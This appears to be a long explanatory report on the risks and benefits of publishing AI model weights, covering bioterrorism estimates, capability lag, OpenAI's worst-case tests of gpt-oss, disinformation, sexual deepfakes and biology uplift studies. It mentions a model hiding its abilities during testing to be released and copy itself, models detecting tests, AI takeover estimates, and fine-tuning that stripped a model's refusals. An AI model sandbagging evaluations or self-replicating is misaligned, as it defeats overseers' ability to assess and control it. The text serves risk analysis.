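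In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated a narrower danger in more detail, that of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He estimated how many people could make a virus without being stopped, how many of them would try, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack.

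| | Without this help from AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths is closer to Greenblatt's 100,000 than it looks. Righetti's figures are medians from many simulations, and in a distribution this skewed, the mean is higher than the median. If his results follow a lognormal curve, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the mean with AI's help would be nearly 60,000 deaths a year. Greenblatt's estimate also covers larger groups of attackers.

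### Safety research as a counterweight

Greenblatt still thought publishing such models was probably good overall, because it could reduce the larger danger of future AI systems taking control from people. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged across possible futures.

Open weights could lower this risk by helping safety researchers outside the big AI companies, who could examine a model's internals, retrain it freely and study a version that never refuses. Greenblatt also thought that powerful open-weight models would make the public more aware of what AI can do, which would help protect against people using AI to seize power.

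The later danger is so large that even a tiny reduction in it would outweigh the deaths from biological weapons. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, and Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is one sixteen-thousandth of that. Publication would therefore save lives overall if each year of it reduced the later deaths by more than that fraction.

By the same arithmetic, if publication instead made the later danger worse by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected deaths. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether open weights make loss of control slightly less or slightly more likely. Greenblatt acknowledged that they could help outsiders build more capable AI, which he thought was probably bad. One reader of the post worried that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing so that its developer would publish it, allowing it to spread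 copies of itself. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights make loss of control more likely, but nobody could measure an effect as small as one part in 16,000.

Greenblatt also assumes that outside researchers need open weights. He wrote that the benefits would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, and that the deaths would probably not be worth accepting if he expected companies and governments to handle future risks well.

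Another reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models for research and keep the most capable ones closed, at least until small models became dangerous too. A reply pointed out that researchers also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and that models of this size could perform nearly as well as the best available. Better tools may make larger models easier to study, but the objection weakens the case for publishing a model just because it is the most powerful.

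### Why Greenblatt did not campaign for release

Despite his conclusion, Greenblatt declined to advocate publishing these models. He called the deaths "a large tax in blood" and the benefit uncertain, and thought other work would achieve more. He also thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively and unilaterally unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

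However, he advised people who worried mainly about loss of control not to campaign against publishing weights either, because he thought publication would probably help their cause and a fight with supporters of open weights would hurt them politically. He wanted them to press companies to keep their existing safety promises, remove dangerous virology from training data and support checks on orders for synthetic DNA. He guessed that removing the data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that strict checks could eliminate most of it as long as models could help amateurs but not advance weapons research.

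In August 2025, Greenblatt applied this reasoning to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, a post about the model's safety tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. He estimated that releasing the model would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation, a figure that took into account that other developers were already releasing risky models. He tentatively supported the release, which he expected to help Redwood's own research, but the expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse it. One commenter thought the model posed almost no risk because it was much less capable than its test scores suggested.

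### Capabilities that would change his answer

Greenblatt expected publishing weights to become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. Outsiders could then use open models to build more dangerous systems, which would weaken or reverse the safety benefit. He set another limit at autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, obtain resources and adjust to obstacles without human help. He was less certain about models that could speed up research into new biological weapons, but thought publishing those would probably be harmful too.

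He estimated in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that by April 2026, AI was making overall AI progress at the leading companies about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He attributed 60% to 80% of that progress to better algorithms, so algorithms would have been improving about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, still below his limit. But these figures reflect the effect of the best closed models, which have improved considerably since, and open models have been following them within months.

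In 2025, Greenblatt thought that large companies and governments would probably not want to release models above these limits, so he saw little need to campaign against releasing them. He recognised, though, that a developer might underestimate what its model could do.

### How reliable the small probabilities are

Nobody has observed enough AI-assisted biological attacks to work out how often they happen, so estimates of their frequency depend on judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and skilled forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter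 said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

After learning that AI had helped beginners in a laboratory trial less than most of them had predicted, the respondents who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk only slightly, to 0.2%. They also came closer to agreeing on how hypothetical future trials would affect the risk. The new figure could still be wrong despite this agreement, because the trial did not measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

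That number is especially hard to estimate. Greenblatt's critics pointed out that terrorists already have easier ways to kill large numbers of people and seldom use them. He agreed that this lowers the risk considerably, but replied that his probabilities were low enough for a few fairly competent attempts to justify them. Public records may also miss many plots. Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or about one every three years, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intended such an attack.

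Uncertainty about the size of an epidemic matters as much as uncertainty about its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts. The median expert thought the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That rise would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 360,000 more if each killed 30 million.

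### Rare benefits and dangerous closed models

Benefits can have heavy tails too. If one team uses an open model to find a cure that nobody else would have found, that could be worth more than millions of ordinary uses. A survey of typical users would probably miss such a cure, just as it would miss a pandemic. Counting extreme harms but not extreme benefits would therefore bias the comparison against release.

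Open weights might also help prevent a few companies or governments from gaining permanent control over everyone else. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that open weights could determine whether people in an AI-dominated future are independent or live as "corporate serfs". The chance that any one release would prevent such control is at least as hard to estimate as the chance that it would lead to a pandemic.

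Closed models can also contribute to such a catastrophe. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his main fear was that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He thought it did not matter whether they published the weights, and said the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army and a security service. Publishing other models would not necessarily prevent this, since a government could use those too.

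Closed models may also help people make biological weapons. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is the difference between open models and well-protected closed ones. But companies were already offering several closed models without safeguards against this danger, and he doubted they had ruled out that these models could help substantially. If closed models are badly protected, publishing weights adds fewer deaths, because more people would die even without publication.

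The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered that estimate to 0.4% if governments also required the most capable models to stay closed, companies made their safeguards harder to get around, and suppliers of synthetic DNA checked their customers and orders. The experts considered these measures together, so their estimates do not show how much of the reduction would come from keeping the weights private.

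### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander argues that societies don't have to settle these probabilities in advance. He notes that the median non-state biological attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI would probably make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so he expects a small disaster first. He expects governments would then quickly ban open-weight models.

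A median of zero is little help in estimating the average of a heavy-tailed distribution, as the table of 1,000 attacks shows. Alexander's argument therefore depends on the warning arriving in time. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none might occur after moderately dangerous models appear and before extremely dangerous ones do. He thinks this is unlikely because AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and he expects AI-assisted hacking to alarm governments even if no such attack occurs.

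A ban on releasing weights after the first disaster would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. It would come in time to prevent the worst disasters only if none of those models could already help cause one, such as a pandemic.

### Three ways to decide

Suppose a developer can publish a full model, publish a version with dangerous biology removed from its training data, or keep the model closed. The possible catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The invented figures below show the effects of each kind of release over one year, compared with keeping the model closed. Each unit of benefit is worth as much as saving one life.

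| Option | Added benefit | Added chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full model | 20,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | +10,000 |
| Publish the filtered model | 8,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | +7,000 |
| Keep the model closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that maximises expected value publishes the full model, because that option has the highest net value. A developer that accepts at most a 0.05% chance of catastrophe publishes the filtered model, the better of the two options that meet that limit. A developer that follows a strict precautionary rule keeps the model closed until it has good evidence that publication could not cause the catastrophe.

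Expected value takes every benefit and harm into account, but small errors in the estimated probabilities can change which model comes out better. If the full model's chance of causing a catastrophe were above 0.13%, the filtered model would be better. Parry and colleagues surveyed experts and forecasters, whose estimates of the chance of a major outbreak differed by far more than that.

A cap on risk prevents large ordinary benefits from justifying an intolerable danger. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that general risk management standards consider opportunities as well as losses, while safety standards concentrate on the probability and severity of harm to people. Tse and colleagues follow the safety approach by setting "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, which they want to trigger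 sooner for open-weight models.

But someone still has to choose the cap and estimate whether a model is below it. A strict cap would also reject the full model even if its benefit were a million units instead of 20,000. A limit on each release does not limit the total risk. If twenty developers each published a model with an independent 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%.

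Precaution makes the most sense when the harm would be irreversible and little is lost by waiting. Seger and colleagues propose a milder version, in which some highly capable models are held back at first. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting before there is good evidence can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected.

The strict rule also fails if keeping the model closed is dangerous. Suppose closed models carry a 0.02% chance of an equally deadly catastrophe, such as a government using them to seize permanent power, and publishing either version would prevent it. The rule then forbids all three options, because each carries some chance of catastrophe.

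## Measuring release against the alternatives

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights can compare what would happen if it published them with what would happen if it didn't. A rule that forbids any risk of catastrophe gives no guidance when keeping the model closed also carries such a risk. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already make possible, and its marginal benefit is the good it adds beyond those same alternatives.

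### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models, based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. An analyst works through them for one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
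3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any added harm.
6. State the assumptions and the main uncertainties.

For example, criminals already send fake emails to steal passwords, and email providers use filters that block many of them. If the filters catch AI-written messages as well as human-written ones, an open model may add little harm even if it writes convincing fakes. If the filters start to fail, providers may be able to improve them, perhaps with the help of the same model.

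In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps. Six were incomplete, and four gave no evidence of marginal risk. One of the six was the paper in which Seger and colleagues argued for holding back some highly capable models. An incomplete study's conclusion could still be right, but the study did not show on its own that open models had made anyone less safe.

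The gaps also help explain why the debate was so heated, since people on opposite sides had often examined different steps. One study showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Critics replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both claims could be true, but neither shows how much an open model helps someone who also has a search engine.

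Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments of their own, judging the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Many image models could run on a phone or laptop, and people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. The judgement about images has held up, but the more capable models of 2026 have made the one about software flaws out of date.

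The paper warns that the six steps cannot determine whether a model should be published. They provide no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, and they leave out the downsides of not releasing the model. They cover only risks that people have already thought of. Most of the seven studies lack evidence of marginal risk, but this doesn't show that the risk is low.

### How the baseline changes the answer

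The marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is the situation release is compared with. The invented figures below show how often people using different tools succeed at a harmful project and at a legitimate one.

| Tool | Harmful project succeeds | Legitimate project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, no AI | 5% | 40% |
| Best closed model, with safeguards | 7% | 70% |
| Best existing open model | 12% | 60% |
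| New open model | 14% | 66% |

Supporters and critics of release could each use one baseline for benefits and another for harms. A supporter could point out that the new model raises success on legitimate tasks by 26 percentage points over a search engine, and success on harmful tasks by only 2 points over the existing open model. A critic could reply that it raises success on harmful tasks by 9 points over a search engine and is worse than the closed model for legitimate tasks.

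Everyone's gain from release is measured against the same baseline, which is the best tool they could use if the developer never released the new model. That tool differs between users. Most legitimate users would stay with the closed model, so they gain nothing from release. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company would use the older open model, so it gains 6 points. An attacker would also use the older open model, because the closed one blocks most harmful requests, and gains 2 points.

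Without the older open model, the hospital would have only the search engine and gain 26 points from the release. The attacker would use the closed model instead and gain 7 points. Earlier open models therefore reduce both the marginal benefit and the marginal risk of a new one.

These results also depend on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

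An alternative can also be good enough for one task but not another. Commey notes that an alternative might match a new model at finding software flaws but not at breaking into a network or preparing a patch. A single score for general ability can hide such differences.

The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A developer usually has to take other companies' releases as given, so their models belong in its baseline. A government considering a rule for every developer can include only the copies people have already downloaded and the models that developers outside its reach would publish anyway, because its rule would affect whether companies publish the rest. A single release could therefore have a very low marginal risk while open models as a whole have a high one.

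Tse and colleagues recommend basing the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below them would get lighter checks. This approach is fairly easy to apply, but it compares the models' abilities rather than the harm they add. An open model can add more harm than a stronger closed one if users can remove the open model's safeguards.

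### How long a closed lead lasts

Closed models usually reach a new level of ability first. The capability lag is the time an open model takes to match them, so it is roughly how long an ability is available only with a developer's safeguards.

In 2024, some organisations that sent comments for NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* estimated that open models take from about six months to a year and a half to match closed ones. Others thought nobody could predict the delay. EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said progress depended mainly on funding, which a few wealthy backers could withdraw.

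The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills by finding earlier closed models that do as well as the latest open ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

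AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few simulations, none of which had defenders trying to stop the attack. Its testers did not use special techniques to improve the open models' performance, so they may have slightly overestimated the lag.

Cost matters to an attacker as well as ability. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An open model can therefore add to harm by making an existing ability cheaper, even if it can do nothing new.

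Later estimates cover general ability as well as cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the organisation's findings, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, describes its own comparisons, also covered in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newest figure is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

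| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | General (DeepSeek V4) | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
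| December 2026 | Raschka | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |

The figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily, partly because each organisation used different tests and models. They also measure from a closed model's public release, so they leave out any time its developer had already been using it privately.

The lag can grow when closed models improve suddenly. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills AISI had seen. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step attack, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model can be well behind the best closed ones and still be able to attack a small, poorly defended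 network.

Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks, it matched a closed model from June. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July but openly available models had become more capable. Defenders still had about five months to prepare, but they had to prepare for more dangerous attacks.

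### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights. OpenAI tested both the version it planned to release and what an attacker could turn the model into. It assumed the attacker had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

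The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. They first rewarded the model for obeying unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then gave one version access to a web browser and trained it on biology questions, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles.

OpenAI compared these versions with its closed model o3 and, in biology, with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The non-profit SecureBio helped run additional biology tests.

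| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, though sometimes by very little |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser |
| Cybersecurity tests | No better on any | Not compared |

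The hacking version improved only slightly. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but against a live system they would probably attract attention.

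OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach that level. OpenAI also used the results to assess whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

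Comparing the altered gpt-oss with other open models exaggerates its advantage, because OpenAI did not give those models the same training. Comparing only unaltered models avoids this problem but does not show which of them an attacker could improve most.

The comparison with o3 in biology has a different weakness. OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the help an attacker might get by tricking the public service. If the public version's safeguards worked well, attackers would have got less help than that, so publishing gpt-oss would have added more risk than the comparison suggests.

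Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their results were noisy, and test scores leave out practical differences such as how easy a model is to run. They still judged the marginal risk to be small, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. But a small marginal risk can be serious when the possible harm is a pandemic. Greenblatt, for example, estimated 2,000 expected deaths from this release. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate the benefits of release, so their results could support publication only alongside a separate judgement that those benefits were large enough.

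### When small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could become dangerously capable without any one of them standing out. Suppose each new open model raises expected harm by 10% over the last. Each developer can truthfully say its own release adds little, but after ten releases expected harm is about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰).

Benefits can build up in the same way. If they grew by 10% with each release, they would also be 2.6 times as high, and the net benefit would grow as long as the models did more good than harm. The series of releases becomes a problem if harm grows faster than the benefits.

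Suppose benefit starts at 100 units and grows by 5% with each release, while harm starts at 20 and grows by 15%. The first release adds 5 units of benefit and 3 of harm. The seventh adds 6.7 units of benefit and 6.9 of harm, and every later release also adds more harm than benefit. Because the percentages stay the same throughout, a developer that looked only at them would see no reason to stop.

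One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for example by comparing every new model with the open models available at the start of 2025. This would show the total change, but the newest developer would also take the blame for abilities that earlier releases had already spread, even though withholding its model would not undo those releases.

Another approach is to set an absolute limit on how capable an open model may be. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review regularly whether accumulated progress calls for a stricter threshold. An absolute limit prevents the most harm when it stops the first model that would cross it, because once one such model is online, applying the limit to others prevents much less.

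### Whether someone else would publish anyway

Developers can argue that holding back a model is pointless because a rival will soon publish something similar. If they are right, publishing mostly changes the timing, which weakens the case for publishing as well as the case against it. For example, if a rival would release an equally good model five months later, publishing now adds only five months of harm and five months of benefit. With a same-day rival release, the marginal risk and benefit would both be close to zero.

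One developer's restraint achieves less when more others could publish. Commey models this by adding the rates at which people could obtain a substitute by different routes, such as theft or a competitor's release. Suppose four developers could each publish an equivalent model, at an average rate of once every two years. Someone waiting for any of them would wait six months on average. The average wait would rise to only eight months if one developer decided never to publish, and to two years if three did.

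This calculation assumes that the developers act independently. If one company's release pushes its competitors to publish sooner, restraint by that company could gain more time than the calculation suggests. Predicting that someone else will publish can also make publication more likely, because developers who believe the prediction have less reason to wait.

The prediction may be correct even when publication is a mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several developers have similar models and all want to do what is best for the world. Each estimates the net benefit of publication, and some estimates are too high. Because any developer can publish alone, the most optimistic developer's estimate determines whether such a model is published.

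If publication would be harmful but each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. A company may therefore be right to expect a rival to publish, but this is not evidence that publication is wise.

The effect is weaker if developers rely on the same tests, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. Commercial motives can make the problem worse, since a developer might publish for profit even if it expects the release to do more harm than good. The opposite error could occur if any one of ten organisations could block a release, because the most pessimistic would decide and useful models would stay closed. But a developer usually cannot stop its rivals from publishing, so the errors tend towards release.

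Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to one another's judgement instead of acting only on their own estimates. Developers could, for example, share their test results and publish only if most of them agreed. This would sometimes hold back a developer that was right when the others were wrong. Companies may also be unwilling to share evidence with competitors, and leading developers could use such an arrangement to protect their position.

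Developers have sometimes delayed publishing weights without an agreement. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Zhipu, say the company first let selected security organisations test GLM-5.3 because the model could be misused. It then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Such a delay gives defenders some time, even if the weights are eventually published.

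### What official reports have recommended

In 2024, NTIA concluded that it would be extremely difficult to quantify the marginal risks and benefits of open models, even if people could predict the models' performance perfectly. It recommended that the US government monitor them and collect better evidence that could support later policy action. Its formal scope excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although it recognised that smaller models could eventually match larger ones.

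NTIA suggested using the abilities of the best closed models as a warning sign, because open models would probably match them within months or years. The closed models of April 2026 were such a warning. But monitoring helps only if governments and defenders can respond before open models catch up, and open models have recently been just a few months behind in cyber skills.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 also treated marginal risk as the right measure for open weights, and said there was broad agreement on this. The 2026 edition gives more attention to the measure's weaknesses. Zhang cites its warning that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Tse and colleagues cite its warnings that small increases in risk can add up across releases and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently during a test, even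 a comparison with the right baseline can give the wrong result.

None of the three reports recommends a general ban on publishing weights. The 2026 edition cautiously accepts release, but only for models too weak to be dangerous, so the hardest cases remain open. Zhang notes that both NTIA and AISI have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that governments still have no clear process for deciding when to use it.

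## Text, image and biology models: predicted harms and what happened

People have argued about whether to publish language models' weights since at least 2019, long enough to compare some early predictions with what happened. They feared that text models would flood the internet with disinformation, that image models would produce sexual pictures of real people, and that models with knowledge of virology would help amateurs make biological weapons. So far, the flood of disinformation has mostly not happened, but image models have produced sexual pictures of real people. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed, partly because researchers can only study substitutes for a real attack.

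### GPT-2 and disinformation

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn an opening sentence into several paragraphs of fluent text. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

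When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this covered only the smaller versions released earlier. Outside researchers had already found that the ability that worried OpenAI was real. Readers often believed GPT-2's text, and extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

Later experiments confirmed that AI-written text can change minds. Bengio and colleagues describe one with 8,221 participants, in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda. In another, with nearly 77,000 participants, conversations with AI models shifted people's views on policy by about 12 points. Persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model.

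There is much less sign of this outside experiments. AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. When AI companies investigated influence campaigns that had used their models, they found little evidence that people shared the AI-generated content widely.

One likely reason is that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Suppose a campaign spends $1,000 on writers and $9,000 on advertising, fake accounts and the staff who run them. If a model made the writing free, the campaign could move that $1,000 to distribution, but it would reach only about 11% more people, however well the model wrote.

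Propagandists also had substitutes for GPT-2. They could hire cheap writers or copy existing articles, and two students built their own version of the model within months. Real audiences are also harder to persuade than participants in an experiment, because they hear competing arguments and may have more to lose by changing their minds.

The 1% figure could be too low, since it counts only AI-generated text that someone recognised. In one study, people who talked with GPT-4o for five minutes took it for a human 77% of the time. The companies' investigations cover only their own services, which a careful propagandist could avoid by running an open model privately.

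Distribution may also get cheaper. An AI agent can write posts, run accounts and reply to people, and Bengio and colleagues think this could make agents more manipulative than chatbots. If agents also halved the other $9,000 of costs in the example, the campaign could reach more than twice as many people. GPT-2's record is therefore weak evidence of what a much more capable open model would do.

The amplification argument would be wrong about disinformation if campaigns that adopted open models reached no more people, and changed no more minds, than similar campaigns that did not. Research so far suggests this may be the case, but nobody has compared such campaigns directly. The explanation based on distribution costs would be less plausible if a campaign's reach rose sharply after it adopted a model, even though it spent no more on accounts and advertising.

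### Sexual images of real people

A teenager can humiliate a classmate by sending a faked sexual image to twenty people, so the difficulty of reaching a large audience, which limits propaganda, hardly matters here. Making the image takes only a photograph and a suitable tool. If the argument about open weights is right, this kind of abuse should therefore increase greatly.

People made abusive sexualised images with photo-editing software long before open image models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 such images of women with older techniques. But in August 2022 the company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could create realistic pictures on an ordinary home computer. Users could fine-tune it to depict a particular person and share the altered version with people who had no technical skill.

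The clearest link between open weights and abuse is in synthetic child sexual abuse material. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, altered open image models have become the most common tools for making it. Offenders have good reason to prefer open models, because a hosted service can block their requests and report them to the police.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month of 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. As the technology improved, the number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse the charity found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

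Counts like these depend partly on how hard analysts look, but extra searching is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 260-fold. Better video models probably explain much of it, which fits the claim that releasing weights amplifies more harm when the model is more capable. The counts do not show how much of the increase would have happened if every developer had kept its weights private.

Adults are victims too, most of them women. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% of respondents, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true share could be higher, because some victims never learn that the images exist.

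Such surveys cannot separate the effect of open weights from that of AI in general, since victims rarely know which model someone used. Closed models have caused the same harm. In January 2026, many users of the social network X used Grok, the closed model built into the site, to undress women in photographs posted there. Grok's developer, xAI, later restricted the feature, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

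Defences have done little to make up for this loss of control. Software for detecting fakes performs about 50% worse on real-world examples than on the usual research test sets. In one study, viewers correctly identified 10.7% of AI-generated videos without warning labels and only 21.6% with them.

Developers can do more to prevent misuse before they release a model than after. In 2023, researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. Bengio and colleagues report that removing sexual content from training data is emerging as an effective way to make this abuse harder. Such filtering helps only with future models.

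The same low cost and adaptability help illustrators, small film-makers and teachers, but nobody has counted the useful images to compare them with the abusive ones. Researchers therefore cannot say whether the harm, which clearly grew, grew by a larger factor than the benefit. The case against open image models would weaken considerably if investigators traced most of the new abusive material to closed services or older editing software. It would also weaken if this kind of abuse had grown just as fast before 2022 as afterwards.

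### Biology on paper

The prediction about biology was that a capable model without safeguards would let people with little training do work that once required a virologist. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure uplift, the improvement a model gives over other tools, on written plans, exam questions or harmless laboratory work.

Early studies found little evidence that language models help with biological attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by the research institute RAND, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans were about equally workable. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND found would still have occurred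 by chance 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial the same year had 100 participants, half of them experts with doctorates and half students. Those with access to GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Both trials were too small to detect a modest effect, and RAND used models from the summer of 2023. Newer models gave a very different result on written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

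The novices using the models often scored lower than the models did alone, so they were not getting all the help the models could give. This gap may shrink as people get more used to working with AI.

Nearly 90% of the participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Most of the main models in the study were closed. If closed services give out such information so readily, publishing weights adds less to what a novice can learn. But a closed service may be more likely to refuse help with an openly stated plan to kill people than to refuse to answer a set question.

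Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked 527 people with little relevant training to plan attacks. The 139 who planned biological attacks each played a lone attacker with $7,500 and were told which agent and target to use. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

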